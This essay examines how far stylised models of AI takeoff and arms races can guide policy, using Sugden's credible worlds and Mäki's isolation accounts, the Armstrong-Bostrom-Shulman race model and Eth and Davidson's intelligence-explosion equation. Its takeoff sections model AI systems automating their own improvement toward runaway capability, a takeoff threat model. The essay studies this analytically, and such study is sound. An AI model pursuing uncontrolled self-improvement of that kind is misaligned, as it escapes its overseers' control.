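# How far stylised models of AI takeoff and arms races can guide real-world strategy

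## What stylised models of AI takeoff and racing are, and what they are used for

A stylised model is a deliberately simple, fully specified description of a system, built so that its author can work out exactly what follows from it. Economists, game theorists and forecasters have built many such models of artificial intelligence (AI). Takeoff models describe how fast AI could improve once AI systems do much of the research that improves them. Racing models describe companies or countries that compete to build the most capable system and may neglect safety to get there first. Advisers to governments and AI developers use the results to argue for speeding up, slowing down or negotiating with a rival. Nobody has yet seen a takeoff or a race of this kind run to its end, so advisers often rely on models where people in other fields would rely on past cases.

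### Models and their targets

*Credible Worlds* (Sugden, 2000) describes each of two celebrated economic models as "a very simple, fully-described and self-contained world". The full description matters most here. A model contains only what its author put in, unlike a real market, where an observer always overlooks something. Anyone with enough patience can therefore check what follows from the model's assumptions, although the result is, in the first place, only a fact about the model.

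To learn how a car will behave in moving air, engineers can put a small wooden copy of it in a wind tunnel. The real car is the target system, the part of the world they want to learn about by using the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*, which uses this example, points out that the copy has the car's shape but not its material. Treating the car as a solid block of wood is an idealisation, an assumption that the modeller knows is false of the target but makes anyway, to simplify the problem or exclude something from it.

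Transfer is the step from "this holds in the model" to "this holds, or tends to hold, in the real-world target", and it can go wrong even when the model is a good one. Suppose shipbuilders tow a 1:100 scale model through a tank and measure the water's resistance. They cannot multiply the reading by a hundred to get the resistance of the full-sized ship, because the two quantities are related in a complicated, nonlinear way that took a great deal of separate study to work out. Shipbuilders can justify the transfer only because they have knowledge about ships and water that the scale model alone could not supply.

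Sometimes there is a general reason to trust an idealisation. A physicist can safely treat an ice rink as frictionless if reducing friction always brings a skater's motion closer to the motion in the model, because conclusions about frictionless ice then hold approximately for very slippery ice. It is much harder to see a similar reason to trust a model in which exactly two developers compete to build advanced AI, because adding a third developer is not a small change like adding a little friction.

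### Three families of models

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and takeoff models estimate how fast that would happen. They centre on a feedback loop in which AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which then do more research. Discoveries tend to get harder as the easy ones run out, so the loop may speed up or slow down, depending on whether each round of improvement adds more research capacity than the next round needs.

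The idea of an AI takeoff is older than most of the mathematics used to model it. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) cites Herbert Simon's 1960 prediction that AI would soon be able to replace all human labour. It also cites a 2013 survey of models of a "technological singularity", or runaway technical progress, and notes that most of those models did not spell out how AI would fit into standard economics. Growth economists have since done that work, motivated partly by history. Output per person in the industrialised countries has grown at a fairly constant rate for two centuries, but growth has sped up over a longer period and for the world as a whole, so it need not stay constant.

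In a simple growth model, machines have replaced workers so completely that output depends only on the stock of capital. Each unit of capital produces *A* units of output a year, and society reinvests a fixed share *s* of that output, so capital grows at the rate *s* × *A*. If *s* is 20 per cent and *A* is 0.25, growth is a constant 5 per cent a year. Trammell and Korinek describe this as capital that can "self-replicate", because machines build more machines. If the machines also do research that raises *A*, the growth rate itself rises, reaching 10 per cent once *A* has doubled and 20 per cent after it doubles again. Capital can then "self-improve". Takeoff models of the AI industry apply the same reasoning more narrowly, to the research that makes AI better.

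Race models describe rivals who can trade safety for speed. They draw on earlier work on military and commercial competition. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) places its model in a line that runs from Thomas Schelling's work on strategy in 1960 through Robert Jervis's 1978 paper on the security dilemma, in which one country arms to protect itself and so frightens others into arming too. From the late 1970s, economists modelled firms competing to develop a new technology. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) treats those models as forerunners of its own, although research in the older models did not expose every competitor to a common disaster. In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman made such a danger central to a model of AI development in which the wish to finish first can lead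 teams to sacrifice safety.

The third family consists of models fitted to past trends. A forecaster takes a quantity that has grown steadily, fits a curve to it and extends the curve. The quantity may be the computing power used to train AI systems, the length of the tasks they can finish on their own, or the efficiency of their software, meaning how little computing power a given level of ability requires. Many forecasts also use scaling laws, which are regular relations between the resources used to train an AI system and its performance. Although this family grew out of measurement, its models are still stylised because a smooth curve leaves out nearly everything that produced the data points.

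Trend models appeal to planners because they yield dates. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) see real predictive signal in some of the inputs, since hardware economics drives the growth of computing power and investors are making informed bets with their own money. They are much less satisfied with the forecasting itself, because few forecasts have come due to calibrate against and the influential models lack independent validation. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Forecasts of when it will arrive also depend a good deal on the method. In early 2026, models based on computing power put AGI in the 2030s, while the most recent large survey of experts had a median of 2047 for a somewhat more demanding milestone.

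### Nash equilibrium and two small games

Race models use the vocabulary of game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A game consists of players, the moves available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of moves. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of moves in which no player can do better by changing only their own move. An equilibrium may be bad for everyone, and a game may have several.

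The most famous example is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the police hold two bank robbers in separate cells, and a prosecutor offers each the same deal. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get only token sentences. The table shows these outcomes as numbers, where higher is better and the first number in each entry is the row player's.

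| | Second robber stays silent | Second robber confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **First robber stays silent** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First robber confesses** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second robber stays silent, the first gets 5 by confessing and 3 by staying silent. If the second confesses, the first gets 1 by confessing and 0 by staying silent. Confessing is better either way, and the same holds for the second robber, so mutual confession is the only Nash equilibrium. Each robber then gets 1, though each would have got 3 if both had stayed silent.

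Only the order of the numbers matters. Game theorists call the payoff for mutual cooperation (here, silence) the reward, *R*, and the payoff for mutual defection (here, confession) the punishment, *P*. Someone who defects alone gets the temptation payoff, *T*, and someone who cooperates alone gets the sucker's payoff, *S*. A game is a prisoner's dilemma when *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*.

The stag hunt, which comes from a passage in Rousseau, changes one thing in this ordering. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, but either can leave the other and hunt hare alone with a good chance of success.

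| | Second hunter: stag | Second hunter: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **First hunter: stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **First hunter: hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Here the reward *R* is greater than both the temptation *T* and *P*, which are both greater than *S*. A hunter who is sure that the other will go for the stag has no reason to desert, so hunting stag together is a Nash equilibrium. Hunting hare separately is another. Cooperation can therefore last, but it can also fail to begin. With these payoffs, hunting stag is the better choice only if the chance that the other hunter will turn up is above three in four, so a hunter who thinks the chances are even should go for hare.

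When these games are applied to AI, "confess" and "hunt hare" stand for racing ahead, and the other two moves stand for holding back. Strategists care which game they are in because each calls for a different approach. In a prisoner's dilemma that the players face only once, a promise to hold back is worthless because each side gains by breaking it whatever the other does, so someone has to change the payoffs, for instance by penalising the side that races. In a stag hunt, it may be enough for each side to convince the other that it will hold back.

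Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, devised the prisoner's dilemma around 1950 to test whether players would actually reach a Nash equilibrium. When two colleagues played it a hundred times in a row, they did not always defect, contrary to the equilibrium prediction. John Nash replied in a written comment that this did not show that defection would be irrational in a game played once. This was arguably the first dispute about transfer in the history of the prisoner's dilemma, because it concerned whether a result about one game applied to people playing a slightly different one.

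### What strategists do with the models

Seventy-five years later, RAND published a model by Abraham and colleagues in which two countries choose between a baseline and an accelerated path to AGI. Depending on the stakes, the game is either a prisoner's dilemma or has the payoff ordering of a stag hunt. The report offers policymakers the model as a "mathematically neutral" way to compare strategies and to distinguish risks inherent in the technology from those that international cooperation could remove. It also draws conclusions about the real world, suggesting that incentives will keep favouring acceleration until countries design ways of coordinating that rest on common knowledge of the dangers.

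The model is only partly neutral. Hawks and doves can both put in their own estimates of the dangers and prizes, but the assumptions that there are two countries and that their payoffs are alike were choices. The report lists eleven assumptions that later work could change, which might affect the game.

Fudenberg and Koh wrote their model in response to a September 2026 call by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, for developers to pace the frontier. Leaders of rival companies soon voiced support. Pacing means limiting the capability of AI systems to what current safety work can support, while racing means developing as fast as possible. They ask when two profit-seeking firms would pace without a government forcing them to, and find that the answer depends on factors such as the risk of disaster and the speed of safety progress. Pacing is harder to sustain in the model when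 firms can temporarily hide their internal capabilities, which Fudenberg and Koh take to highlight the importance of transparency. They add in a footnote that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, which would require extending them from firms to states as well as from the model to real firms.

None of these models is accurate, and none is presented as accurate. In the basic version of the RAND model, the two countries each decide once, simultaneously, and exactly one of them is certain to develop AGI. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety research advances at a constant speed whatever the firms do, and development has no direct cost. These assumptions are false of the AI industry, or at best drastic simplifications, so acting on conclusions that follow from them needs some justification.

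Economists faced the question long before AI strategists did, because much of economic theory consists of models like these. The philosophy of economics offers four answers. Sugden holds that a model describes an invented world, from which we may reason by induction to our own. The more believable it is that the invented world could have been real, the more confident we can be in the inference. Mäki (2009), in *MISSing the World. Models as Isolations and Credible Surrogate Systems*, holds that false assumptions can act like laboratory controls, excluding other influences so that one real mechanism can be seen in isolation. Cartwright (2009), in *If No Capacities then No Credible Worlds. But Can Models Reveal Capacities?*, agrees that models generally serve to isolate, but thinks that the results of economic models depend so heavily on unrealistic assumptions about their own set-up that a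 leap to any real situation "seems a bad bet". The fourth and most modest answer is that a model can be useful without resembling the world, because a credible model can show that something is possible. That can be enough to weaken a belief that it could never happen or that its opposite must happen.

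## The view that a model describes a possible world like ours

Robert Sugden, who builds economic models himself, asked how we can learn about real cities and markets from imaginary ones. He thinks some of the best models came from modellers who made up a simple world, worked out what would happen in it, and invited readers to judge whether the real world works in a similar way. The usual view is that a modeller starts with a real city and takes things away until only the essentials are left. Sugden developed his view from two celebrated models, neither of which leads to a clearly testable prediction.

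### The checkerboard and the used-car market

Black and white Americans often live in separate neighbourhoods. Public policy or strong prejudice could produce that pattern, but in a 1978 book the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether a much milder dislike of being heavily outnumbered by the other group might be enough. He told his readers to draw a grid of 64 squares and scatter dimes and pennies over it to represent the two groups, leaving some squares empty. A coin counts as content if, say, at least a third of its neighbours are of its own kind, so a dime next to two dimes and four pennies is content. The reader moves each discontented coin to the nearest empty square where it would be content, until none are left to move.

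The coins nearly always end up in sharply separated blocks, even though nobody in this imaginary city insists on living apart from the other group. Sugden ran the model on a computer and got the same result. Each move changes both the neighbourhood a coin leaves and the one it joins, so one departure can set off others.

George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market has a similar design. Owners know how good their cars are, while buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. Every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car ought to change hands. But at any price *p*, only owners who value their cars at less than *p* will sell. If quality is spread evenly, the average car on sale is worth *p*/2 to its owner and 3*p*/4 to a buyer. Buyers will not pay *p* for that, so no trade takes place. If sellers know as little as buyers, trade goes ahead.

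Neither world is a real one with parts removed. Sugden asks what one would have to take away from Norwich, where he works, to turn it into a grid of identical squares. There is no obvious answer, because Schelling built the grid from scratch for its convenience. (Mäki disagrees about what follows, since he thinks that an invented world can isolate a real mechanism too.)

### Three inferences from a model to the world

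Schelling and Akerlof wanted readers to accept that mild preferences tend to produce sharp segregation, and that hidden information tends to drive good products off the market. These claims are more general than their models, which don't match the world exactly: no American city has 64 squares, and people do buy used cars. Deduction alone cannot establish the general claims. Schelling could make his result strictly correct by listing every condition behind it, such as people living on a checkerboard and coming in just two colours. But as Sugden points out, the result would then be a theorem with no implications for actual cities.

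Sugden describes three ways of reasoning from a model to the real world. Each starts from the premise that, in the model world, some set of causes *F* produces a regularity *R*. In Schelling's model, *F* is the mild preference and *R* is sharp segregation.

| Inference | What we know about the real world | What we infer about the real world |
|---|---|---|
| **Explanation** | *F* operates and *R* occurs | *F* causes *R* |
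| **Prediction** | *F* operates | *R* occurs |
| **Abduction** | *R* occurs | *F* operates |

All three inferences could fail even if the model contains no mistakes. The explanation would be wrong if a city had both the mild preference and the segregation, but public policy had caused all the segregation. The prediction would be wrong if housing were so scarce that hardly anyone could move. Abduction, or reasoning from an effect back to its cause, would go wrong in a city where strong prejudice had produced the same pattern. Each inference needs *F* to cause *R* in general, but the model establishes this only for an invented case. Sugden calls the step from that case to the general claim an inductive leap.

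The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill held that social causes combine like forces in mechanics, where the total effect is the sum of the separate effects. A cause would then make the same contribution everywhere, and a result from a checkerboard would hold in Chicago once the effects of everything else were added. Mill argued for this on the grounds that societies are made up of individuals and obey the laws of individual human nature. Sugden replies that this shows, at most, that social facts break down into facts about individuals, not that causes act separately. A price rise that reduces consumption in one set of circumstances need not do so in another. The philosopher Daniel Hausman defended Mill's assumption by pointing to its success in economics, but Sugden thinks this begs the question, because economists may have succeeded by relying on models based on it only where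 they had other grounds for thinking that the effects of the causes were additive.

Sugden's alternative is a kind of everyday induction. Someone who has seen segregated housing in Baltimore, Philadelphia, New York, Detroit and Pittsburgh will expect to find it in Cleveland. They expect this because they assume that the forces at work in Cleveland, whatever they are, resemble those in similar cities, not because they have deduced it from a law. Each city can therefore serve as a model of the others. Sugden asks why an imaginary city could not serve too, particularly if its pattern of segregation persists when the grid is changed. He doubts that Cleveland's geography is much more like Baltimore's than like a checkerboard.

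This overlooks an important difference between real cities and Schelling's checkerboard. Baltimore and Cleveland probably share causes that no economist has noticed, so a person can use Baltimore to predict segregation in Cleveland without knowing what produces it, but the checkerboard contains only the causes that Schelling put there. Sugden partly answers this problem by inferring similar causes from similar effects. Both real cities and the checkerboard have sharp boundaries between groups, which shift over time while the segregation persists. *How fictional accounts can explain* (Sugden, 2012) adds that simple models that reproduce an observed pattern are hard to build, so building one is itself some evidence. The argument is good, but it requires effects that somebody has observed.

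### What makes an invented world credible

Sugden judges a model by whether its invented world could have been real, and he compares a credible model to a realistic novel. The novelist may invent every person and event, but the book fails if somebody acts out of character or a historical story contains an anachronism.

A credible model's assumptions should be coherent as well as free of contradiction. Sugden is suspicious of models whose people are supremely rational in one context and follow crude rules of thumb in another, because the author may have chosen the mixture to get a particular result. The assumptions should also fit what we know about causes in the real world. Schelling's do, since psychologists and sociologists have found that many people have at least mild preferences of the kind he assumes. Other details can be arbitrary as long as they are representative. A novelist who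 needs a middle-aged Englishman can call him Frank, make him 48 and have him live in Ipswich, but should not give him a name that no Englishman would have. Similarly, it does no harm that Akerlof's buyers value cars at exactly 50 per cent more than their owners do.

These are matters of judgement, and Sugden accepts that economists will judge differently. His account is based on similarity between the model and the world. Credibility is one aspect of that similarity, and is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation. An economist who thinks people mostly choose rationally will see more similarity in a model of rational choosers than a colleague who thinks they mostly follow habits and biases. The philosopher Julian Reiss objected that a scientist's upbringing and theoretical tastes have no bearing on whether a model really explains anything. Sugden answered that philosophers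 cannot supply an objective test, and that a research community earns its authority by discovering unexpected but predictable regularities. Morgan (2025), in *Alternative worlds*, likewise finds that economists have no simple rules for accepting or rejecting an invented economic world, and judge it by what they know of the real one.

On this account, two advisers can read the same race model and reasonably disagree about how much it tells them, and the people who build such models do not yet have a record of successful predictions to settle the matter. Even so, anyone who uses a race model to recommend a policy has to defend the model's world as one that might be ours. Sugden (2023) argues in *Good and bad justifications of analytical modelling* that theorists act in bad faith when they promote a model as an explanation and then, when an audience knows enough to challenge it, describe it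 as a mere exercise.

### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013 report; 2016 journal article) describes several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Capability matters much more than corner-cutting when *μ* is large, but a weak team can easily overtake a strong one by skimping on precautions when *μ* is small.

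A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity, or how much it minds a rival's safe win. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues solve the game for three information settings. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the second, the private setting, each team knows only its own capability. In the third, the public setting, every team knows all teams' capabilities.

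The public setting is easy to work through for two teams. Write Δ for the leader's advantage in capability and *s* for the safety level that the leader chooses. If the second team lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*), because with probability *s* it gets the payoff from a rival's safe success. To overtake, it must make up the gap by taking fewer precautions, which means a safety level just below *s* − Δ. Having won, it can then expect a payoff of about *s* − Δ. Overtaking does not pay as long as

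*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1. This is the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give. (There are also equilibria with an even less careful leader, but in those the second team takes so few precautions that it would regret winning.)

Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.8. The leader's safety is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so the chance of disaster is three in four. The second team's expected payoff is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 if it lets the leader win. It could overtake only with a safety level below 0.05, so it has nothing to gain by trying. If enmity falls to 0.4, the leader's safety doubles to 0.5 and the chance of disaster drops to one in two. With a lead of 0.8 or more, however, the leader is completely safe at either level of enmity, so the same reduction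 has no effect. Mill's assumption fails even inside this small model, because the effect of enmity depends on the size of the lead. An adviser could not assume that halving enmity would add 0.25 to safety in other cases.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised by what information does. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| What the teams know | *μ* = 2, enmity 1 | *μ* = 0.5, enmity 0.5 |
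|---|---|---|
| **Nobody's capability** | 0% | 50% |
| **Only their own** | 33% | 78% |
| **Everyone's** | 42% | 67% |

In both columns, the outcome is safest when neither team knows anything, and Armstrong and colleagues find that this holds throughout their model. Each team then has an even chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount *x* raises a team's chance of winning by *x*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds a risk of disaster of *x* in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance at *s* = *μ*/(2*e*), which is 1 in the left-hand column. Teams that know more can see when a gamble is worthwhile. In the private setting, a team with capability *c* chooses safety *c*/(1 + *e*), up to the maximum of 1, so weak teams take the most risk. In the public setting, the leader takes large risks when the race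 is close.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, making capabilities public raises the danger when enmity and *μ* are high and reduces it when both are low. They therefore suggest, for example, encouraging teams to share information in some circumstances and keep it secret in others, though they warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make pacing harder. The firms in their model set a speed at every date and can react to each other, whereas the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose once and never have to check whether a rival is keeping to an agreement.

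### Could this race have been real?

Much of this world passes Sugden's test. Evenly spread capabilities and identical enmity are details like Frank's age and home town. Many real competitors want to be first, and precautions often take time. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest a believable way for teams to reach the equilibrium without solving equations, as each lowers its safety little by little in response to the others.

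How plausible other parts of the model seem depends on what the reader already believes about AI. Each team chooses its level of safety once, and the AI then either works or causes a disaster, with no chance to test it and pull back. The disaster is equally bad for everybody, a feature that *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) highlights when it restates the model. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the first AI will be extremely powerful. A reader who agrees can accept that such a race could happen, but one who expects gradual progress with many small accidents will find it much harder to believe.

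A more serious flaw in the setting with no information is that teams have no idea how good they are at building AI but know exactly how their precautions affect the risk. A team knows, for example, that lowering its safety from 0.5 to 0.4 adds ten percentage points to the chance of a disaster if it wins. Armstrong and colleagues plausibly defend the teams' ignorance of their own ability by pointing out that AI researchers know what resources they have but not how hard AI is to build or which route will lead there. Combining that ignorance with exact knowledge of the risk looks like the mixture of assumptions that Sugden warns about, and the finding that ignorance is always safest depends on this combination. The result about leads and enmity also requires exact knowledge of the risk, but there the teams are at least well informed about everything else.

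### An induction without past cases

Schelling's readers could compare the segregation on his checkerboard with segregation in real cities, but readers of an AI race model have no finished race to compare it with. This rules out two of Sugden's three inferences, explanation and abduction, because both start from a regularity that has already occurred. Only prediction is left, without the comparison of effects that made the checkerboard persuasive. Sugden also remarks that segregation occurs in many very different cities, which suggests that it isn't caused by the features that differ between them. AI strategists can't reason this way because they have no comparable range of cases.

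Sugden's defenders can reply by describing the regularity more broadly, as people taking less care when they compete to be first. There are past cases of this, and economists have measured some of them. Hill and Stein (2024), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied scientists who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins and deposit them in a public archive. The archive scores each structure on how well it fits the experimental data, which gives an objective measure of the quality of the work. Hill and Stein estimated how important each structure would have looked before anyone started on it. Structures at the 90th percentile of importance were 60 per cent more likely to involve a race between teams than those at the 10th. Scientists also finished them more than two months faster, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

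Work on important proteins might be worse simply because those proteins are harder to study. Hill and Stein checked this by looking at publicly funded groups that aimed to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and cared less about publishing first. The link between importance and poor quality was weaker in those groups, as it should be if competition makes researchers rush. This is good evidence for the general mechanism, and it comes from scientists whose careers were at stake.

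The study is still only a partial analogue. The scientists could not see how far their rivals had got, so it does not test the formula for a leader whose advantage everyone knows. The winner also did not take everything. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish. If scientists rush for such a modest advantage, AI developers might rush more for a bigger one, but the scientists were risking a poor structure, not a catastrophe. Later teams also restored most of the lost quality, whereas the disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves nobody to repair the damage. Hill and Stein (2025) put the cost of the later teams' improvements at between 1.5 and 8.8 billion dollars since 1971.

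A laboratory experiment comes closer to testing how a lead affects caution. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Domingos and Han had pairs of people choose repeatedly between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps, which raised the player's own risk of a setback. Players who were ahead tended to choose the unsafe move less often, while those who had fallen behind kept choosing it. The direction of this result fits a model in which a bigger lead allows more care. However, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, who used the same game to study AI systems in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), point out that the result about position came from exploratory analysis. Domingos and Han's preplanned comparison, between two levels of risk, showed no clear difference. Also, only a player who had won or tied could suffer the setback,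 so unsafe moves did not endanger the rival.

Analogues are much less helpful for estimating how large a danger is. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) used groups of broadly comparable past cases to estimate the chance that AGI will cause human extinction by 2070. His estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interpreted and combined the groups. Past races give a strategist fair grounds for expecting fiercer competition to reduce care, but they do not supply values for enmity or *μ*. Without those values, nobody can tell whether making capabilities public would raise or lower the danger.

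## The view that a model isolates one mechanism of the real world

Physics teachers sometimes pump the air out of a glass tube and drop a coin and a feather down it, and the two land together. Feathers don't fall like that outdoors, but the demonstration shows what gravity does by itself, and gravity pulls on outdoor feathers too. Uskali Mäki thinks that false assumptions in a model work like the pump, removing other influences so that one mechanism can be studied alone. On his account, a model of AI development doesn't have to resemble the whole AI industry, as long as it contains one mechanism that also operates there. This view is attractive when no AI race or takeoff has finished, because people can often examine the parts of a mechanism before anyone has seen its full effect.

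### False assumptions as controls

An astronomer who wants to study the pull between the sun and one planet can assume that the other planets and moons exert no force. An economist who wants to know why countries trade can assume a world of two countries that each make a single product. Mäki, who gives both examples, calls such assumptions "strategic falsehoods". The astronomer knows that the other planets and moons exert a force, and leaves it out on purpose. Modellers also leave things out by never mentioning them.

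A model of this kind supports conclusions about a cause, and only indirectly supports predictions about what will happen. Wind can carry a feather upwards while gravity still pulls it down. Similarly, competition could push AI developers towards carelessness even in a decade when they became more careful, because a new law or a frightening accident had a stronger effect. Mäki points out that an outcome is secure in a model because the modeller can block every disturbance, but nobody can do that in the real world, so the outcome is fragile there. A good model can therefore be right about the cause even when the expected outcome fails to appear, but defenders of a bad model can always blame a disturbance too.

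Unlike an experimenter, a modeller has only a description of the mechanism, which weakens the comparison with experiments. In the tube, real gravity pulls on a real feather, so the result could have surprised the physicist. If a modeller's description is wrong, removing the disturbances will not expose the error. Mäki therefore has to explain how an invented model can teach us about the real world.

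### Standing for a target and resembling it

Mäki distinguishes what a model stands for from whether it resembles that target. Modellers can choose the target, but choosing it doesn't make the model resemble it. The same distinction applies to a metro map, which stands for a railway network and resembles it in the order of the stations but not in the distances between them. Passengers don't mind the wrong distances, because they only want to know where to change trains. When a line closes, an old map still stands for the network, although it no longer resembles it as it should.

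By his definition, a model represents a target when a user takes it to stand for that target, for some purpose and audience, and adds a commentary that explains how these parts fit together. Using the model this way must also raise a genuine question about whether it resembles the target. The modeller must be able to achieve that resemblance, and it must matter for the purpose, since any two things are alike in countless ways.

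A model needs commentary on how to read it, such as a note on a metro map that distances are not to scale. Economists sometimes put this commentary in the published paper and sometimes leave it partly unstated in a seminar. It can greatly affect what the model has to get right. One adviser might use the race model of Armstrong and colleagues to argue that close races are more dangerous than lopsided ones, which requires real teams to respond to a close rival roughly as the modelled teams do. Another might use the same formula to calculate the chance of disaster, which also requires a real value for enmity, which nobody has.

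### Surrogate and substitute systems

Mäki calls a model a surrogate system when people study it in place of a target they want to learn about, and a substitute system when they study it for its own sake, without concern for whether it resembles anything. A surrogate may still turn out to resemble its target poorly, but Mäki considers that a lesser failure than never asking whether it does.

A model's equations alone do not determine which kind of system it is. A game theorist might work out what happens in a race between a thousand teams because the algebra is interesting. Mäki regards such exploration as honourable scientific work, and he allows that one group of researchers may explore a model while another compares the results with the world. Critics of economics have long complained that nobody makes the comparison.

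Mäki lists several replies an economist could give to this complaint. The model's link to the world may be very indirect, it may become clear as the model develops, or the work may produce tools for better models later. Mäki concedes that such cases are hard to judge. The replies are a little too convenient, since almost any model could be defended by promising future relevance. A theorist with time to spare may reasonably rely on that promise, but a government about to act on a model needs someone to have already compared it with the world.

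### The dispute with Sugden

Sugden denied that Schelling's checkerboard is a real city with parts removed. He also noticed that many assumptions add features the real world lacks. For example, economists often assume that everyone in a market has perfect information, which seems to give people a superhuman power.

Mäki replies that this assumption removes the entire process of searching for and interpreting information, just as assuming that some quantity adjusts instantly removes the process of adjustment. Adding something can also remove something else, as when chemists purify a substance by adding a cleaning agent. Mäki uses "isolation" for what a finished model achieves, whereas Sugden took it to mean a way of building one. Schelling could therefore invent his city from nothing and still end up with a system in which preferences about neighbours act undisturbed. Mäki concludes that the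 two accounts are compatible and describe different aspects of the same activity, though he admits that doubts may remain.

In *Credible worlds, capacities and mechanisms* (2009), Sugden still presented isolation and credible worlds as alternative answers to how models help us understand the world. Grüne-Yanoff, in *Isolation Is Not Characteristic of Models*, objects that to isolate something, a person has to start with a concrete environment and control the influences in it. Modellers typically postulate their assumptions instead, and look for a connection to real situations afterwards.

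Mäki can reply that this is again a point about how people build models, but Grüne-Yanoff has identified a real difference. An experimenter who pumps the air out of a real tube knows that whatever remains in it is real, but a modeller who invents a world has no such guarantee about its mechanism. Calling the model an isolation assumes that the mechanism exists outside the model, so the word cannot be evidence that it does.

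A strategist would also look for different evidence under the two accounts. Sugden's best examples depend on effects that people have already observed, while Mäki asks about the mechanism. He distinguishes a mechanism that is conceivable, given our general beliefs about people and society, from one that is plausible, meaning that it is probably at work in the target. Showing that a conceivable mechanism is plausible takes evidence about particular cases. Researchers can gather some of that evidence before a takeoff happens, by measuring how much AI contributes to research and how quickly discoveries get harder.

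### A feedback loop in one equation

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, contains a model simple enough to test Mäki's account. Eth and Davidson ask what would happen if AI systems could do all the research that improves AI software while the amount of computer hardware stayed fixed. Software here means nearly everything except hardware, including training methods and data. A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of progress under these conditions.

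They begin with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If instead each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the first still takes two months, but the second takes a month and a half, and each later one is quicker still.

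The same reasoning fits into one equation. Let *A* be the efficiency of the software, measured by how much research the fixed stock of computers can do, and let *A* start at 1. Progress depends on research effort *R*, so

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *R*,

where *k* is a constant. AI supplies the effort. With a fixed amount of computing power *C*, the effort is *R* = *C* × *A*, and the growth rate becomes *k* × *C* × *A*. If nothing else mattered, each doubling would take half as long as the one before.

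But ideas get harder to find. Eth and Davidson capture this with *r*, the returns to research, which is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort (all the research anyone has ever done on the software). To double efficiency once, cumulative research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), where ^ means "to the power of". Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last. Dividing the growth rate by *A*^(1/*r*) builds this into the equation:

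growth rate of *A* = *k* × *C* × *A*^(1 − 1/*r*).

If *r* is above 1, the power is positive, so growth speeds up as the software improves. If *r* is exactly 1, the growth rate is constant. If *r* is below 1, growth slows down.

Suppose the first doubling takes six months, roughly Eth and Davidson's estimate of the pace in early 2025, when human researchers did most of the work. Suppose also that researchers working in parallel never duplicate each other's efforts. Each doubling of *A* then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1 − 1/*r*). At *r* = 1.2 this factor is 1.12, so each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the last. At *r* = 0.8 the factor is 0.84, so each doubling takes about 1.19 times as long.

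| | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First doubling** | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| **Second doubling** | 7.1 months | 6 months | 5.3 months |
| **Fifth doubling** | 12 months | 6 months | 3.8 months |
| **Tenth doubling** | 28.5 months | 6 months | 2.1 months |
| **First ten doublings together** | 148 months | 60 months | 38 months |
| **Gain in efficiency after 55 months** | about 56-fold | about 570-fold | infinite |

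The infinity arises because the doubling times at *r* = 1.2 shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to 6 ÷ (1 − 0.891), or about 55 months.

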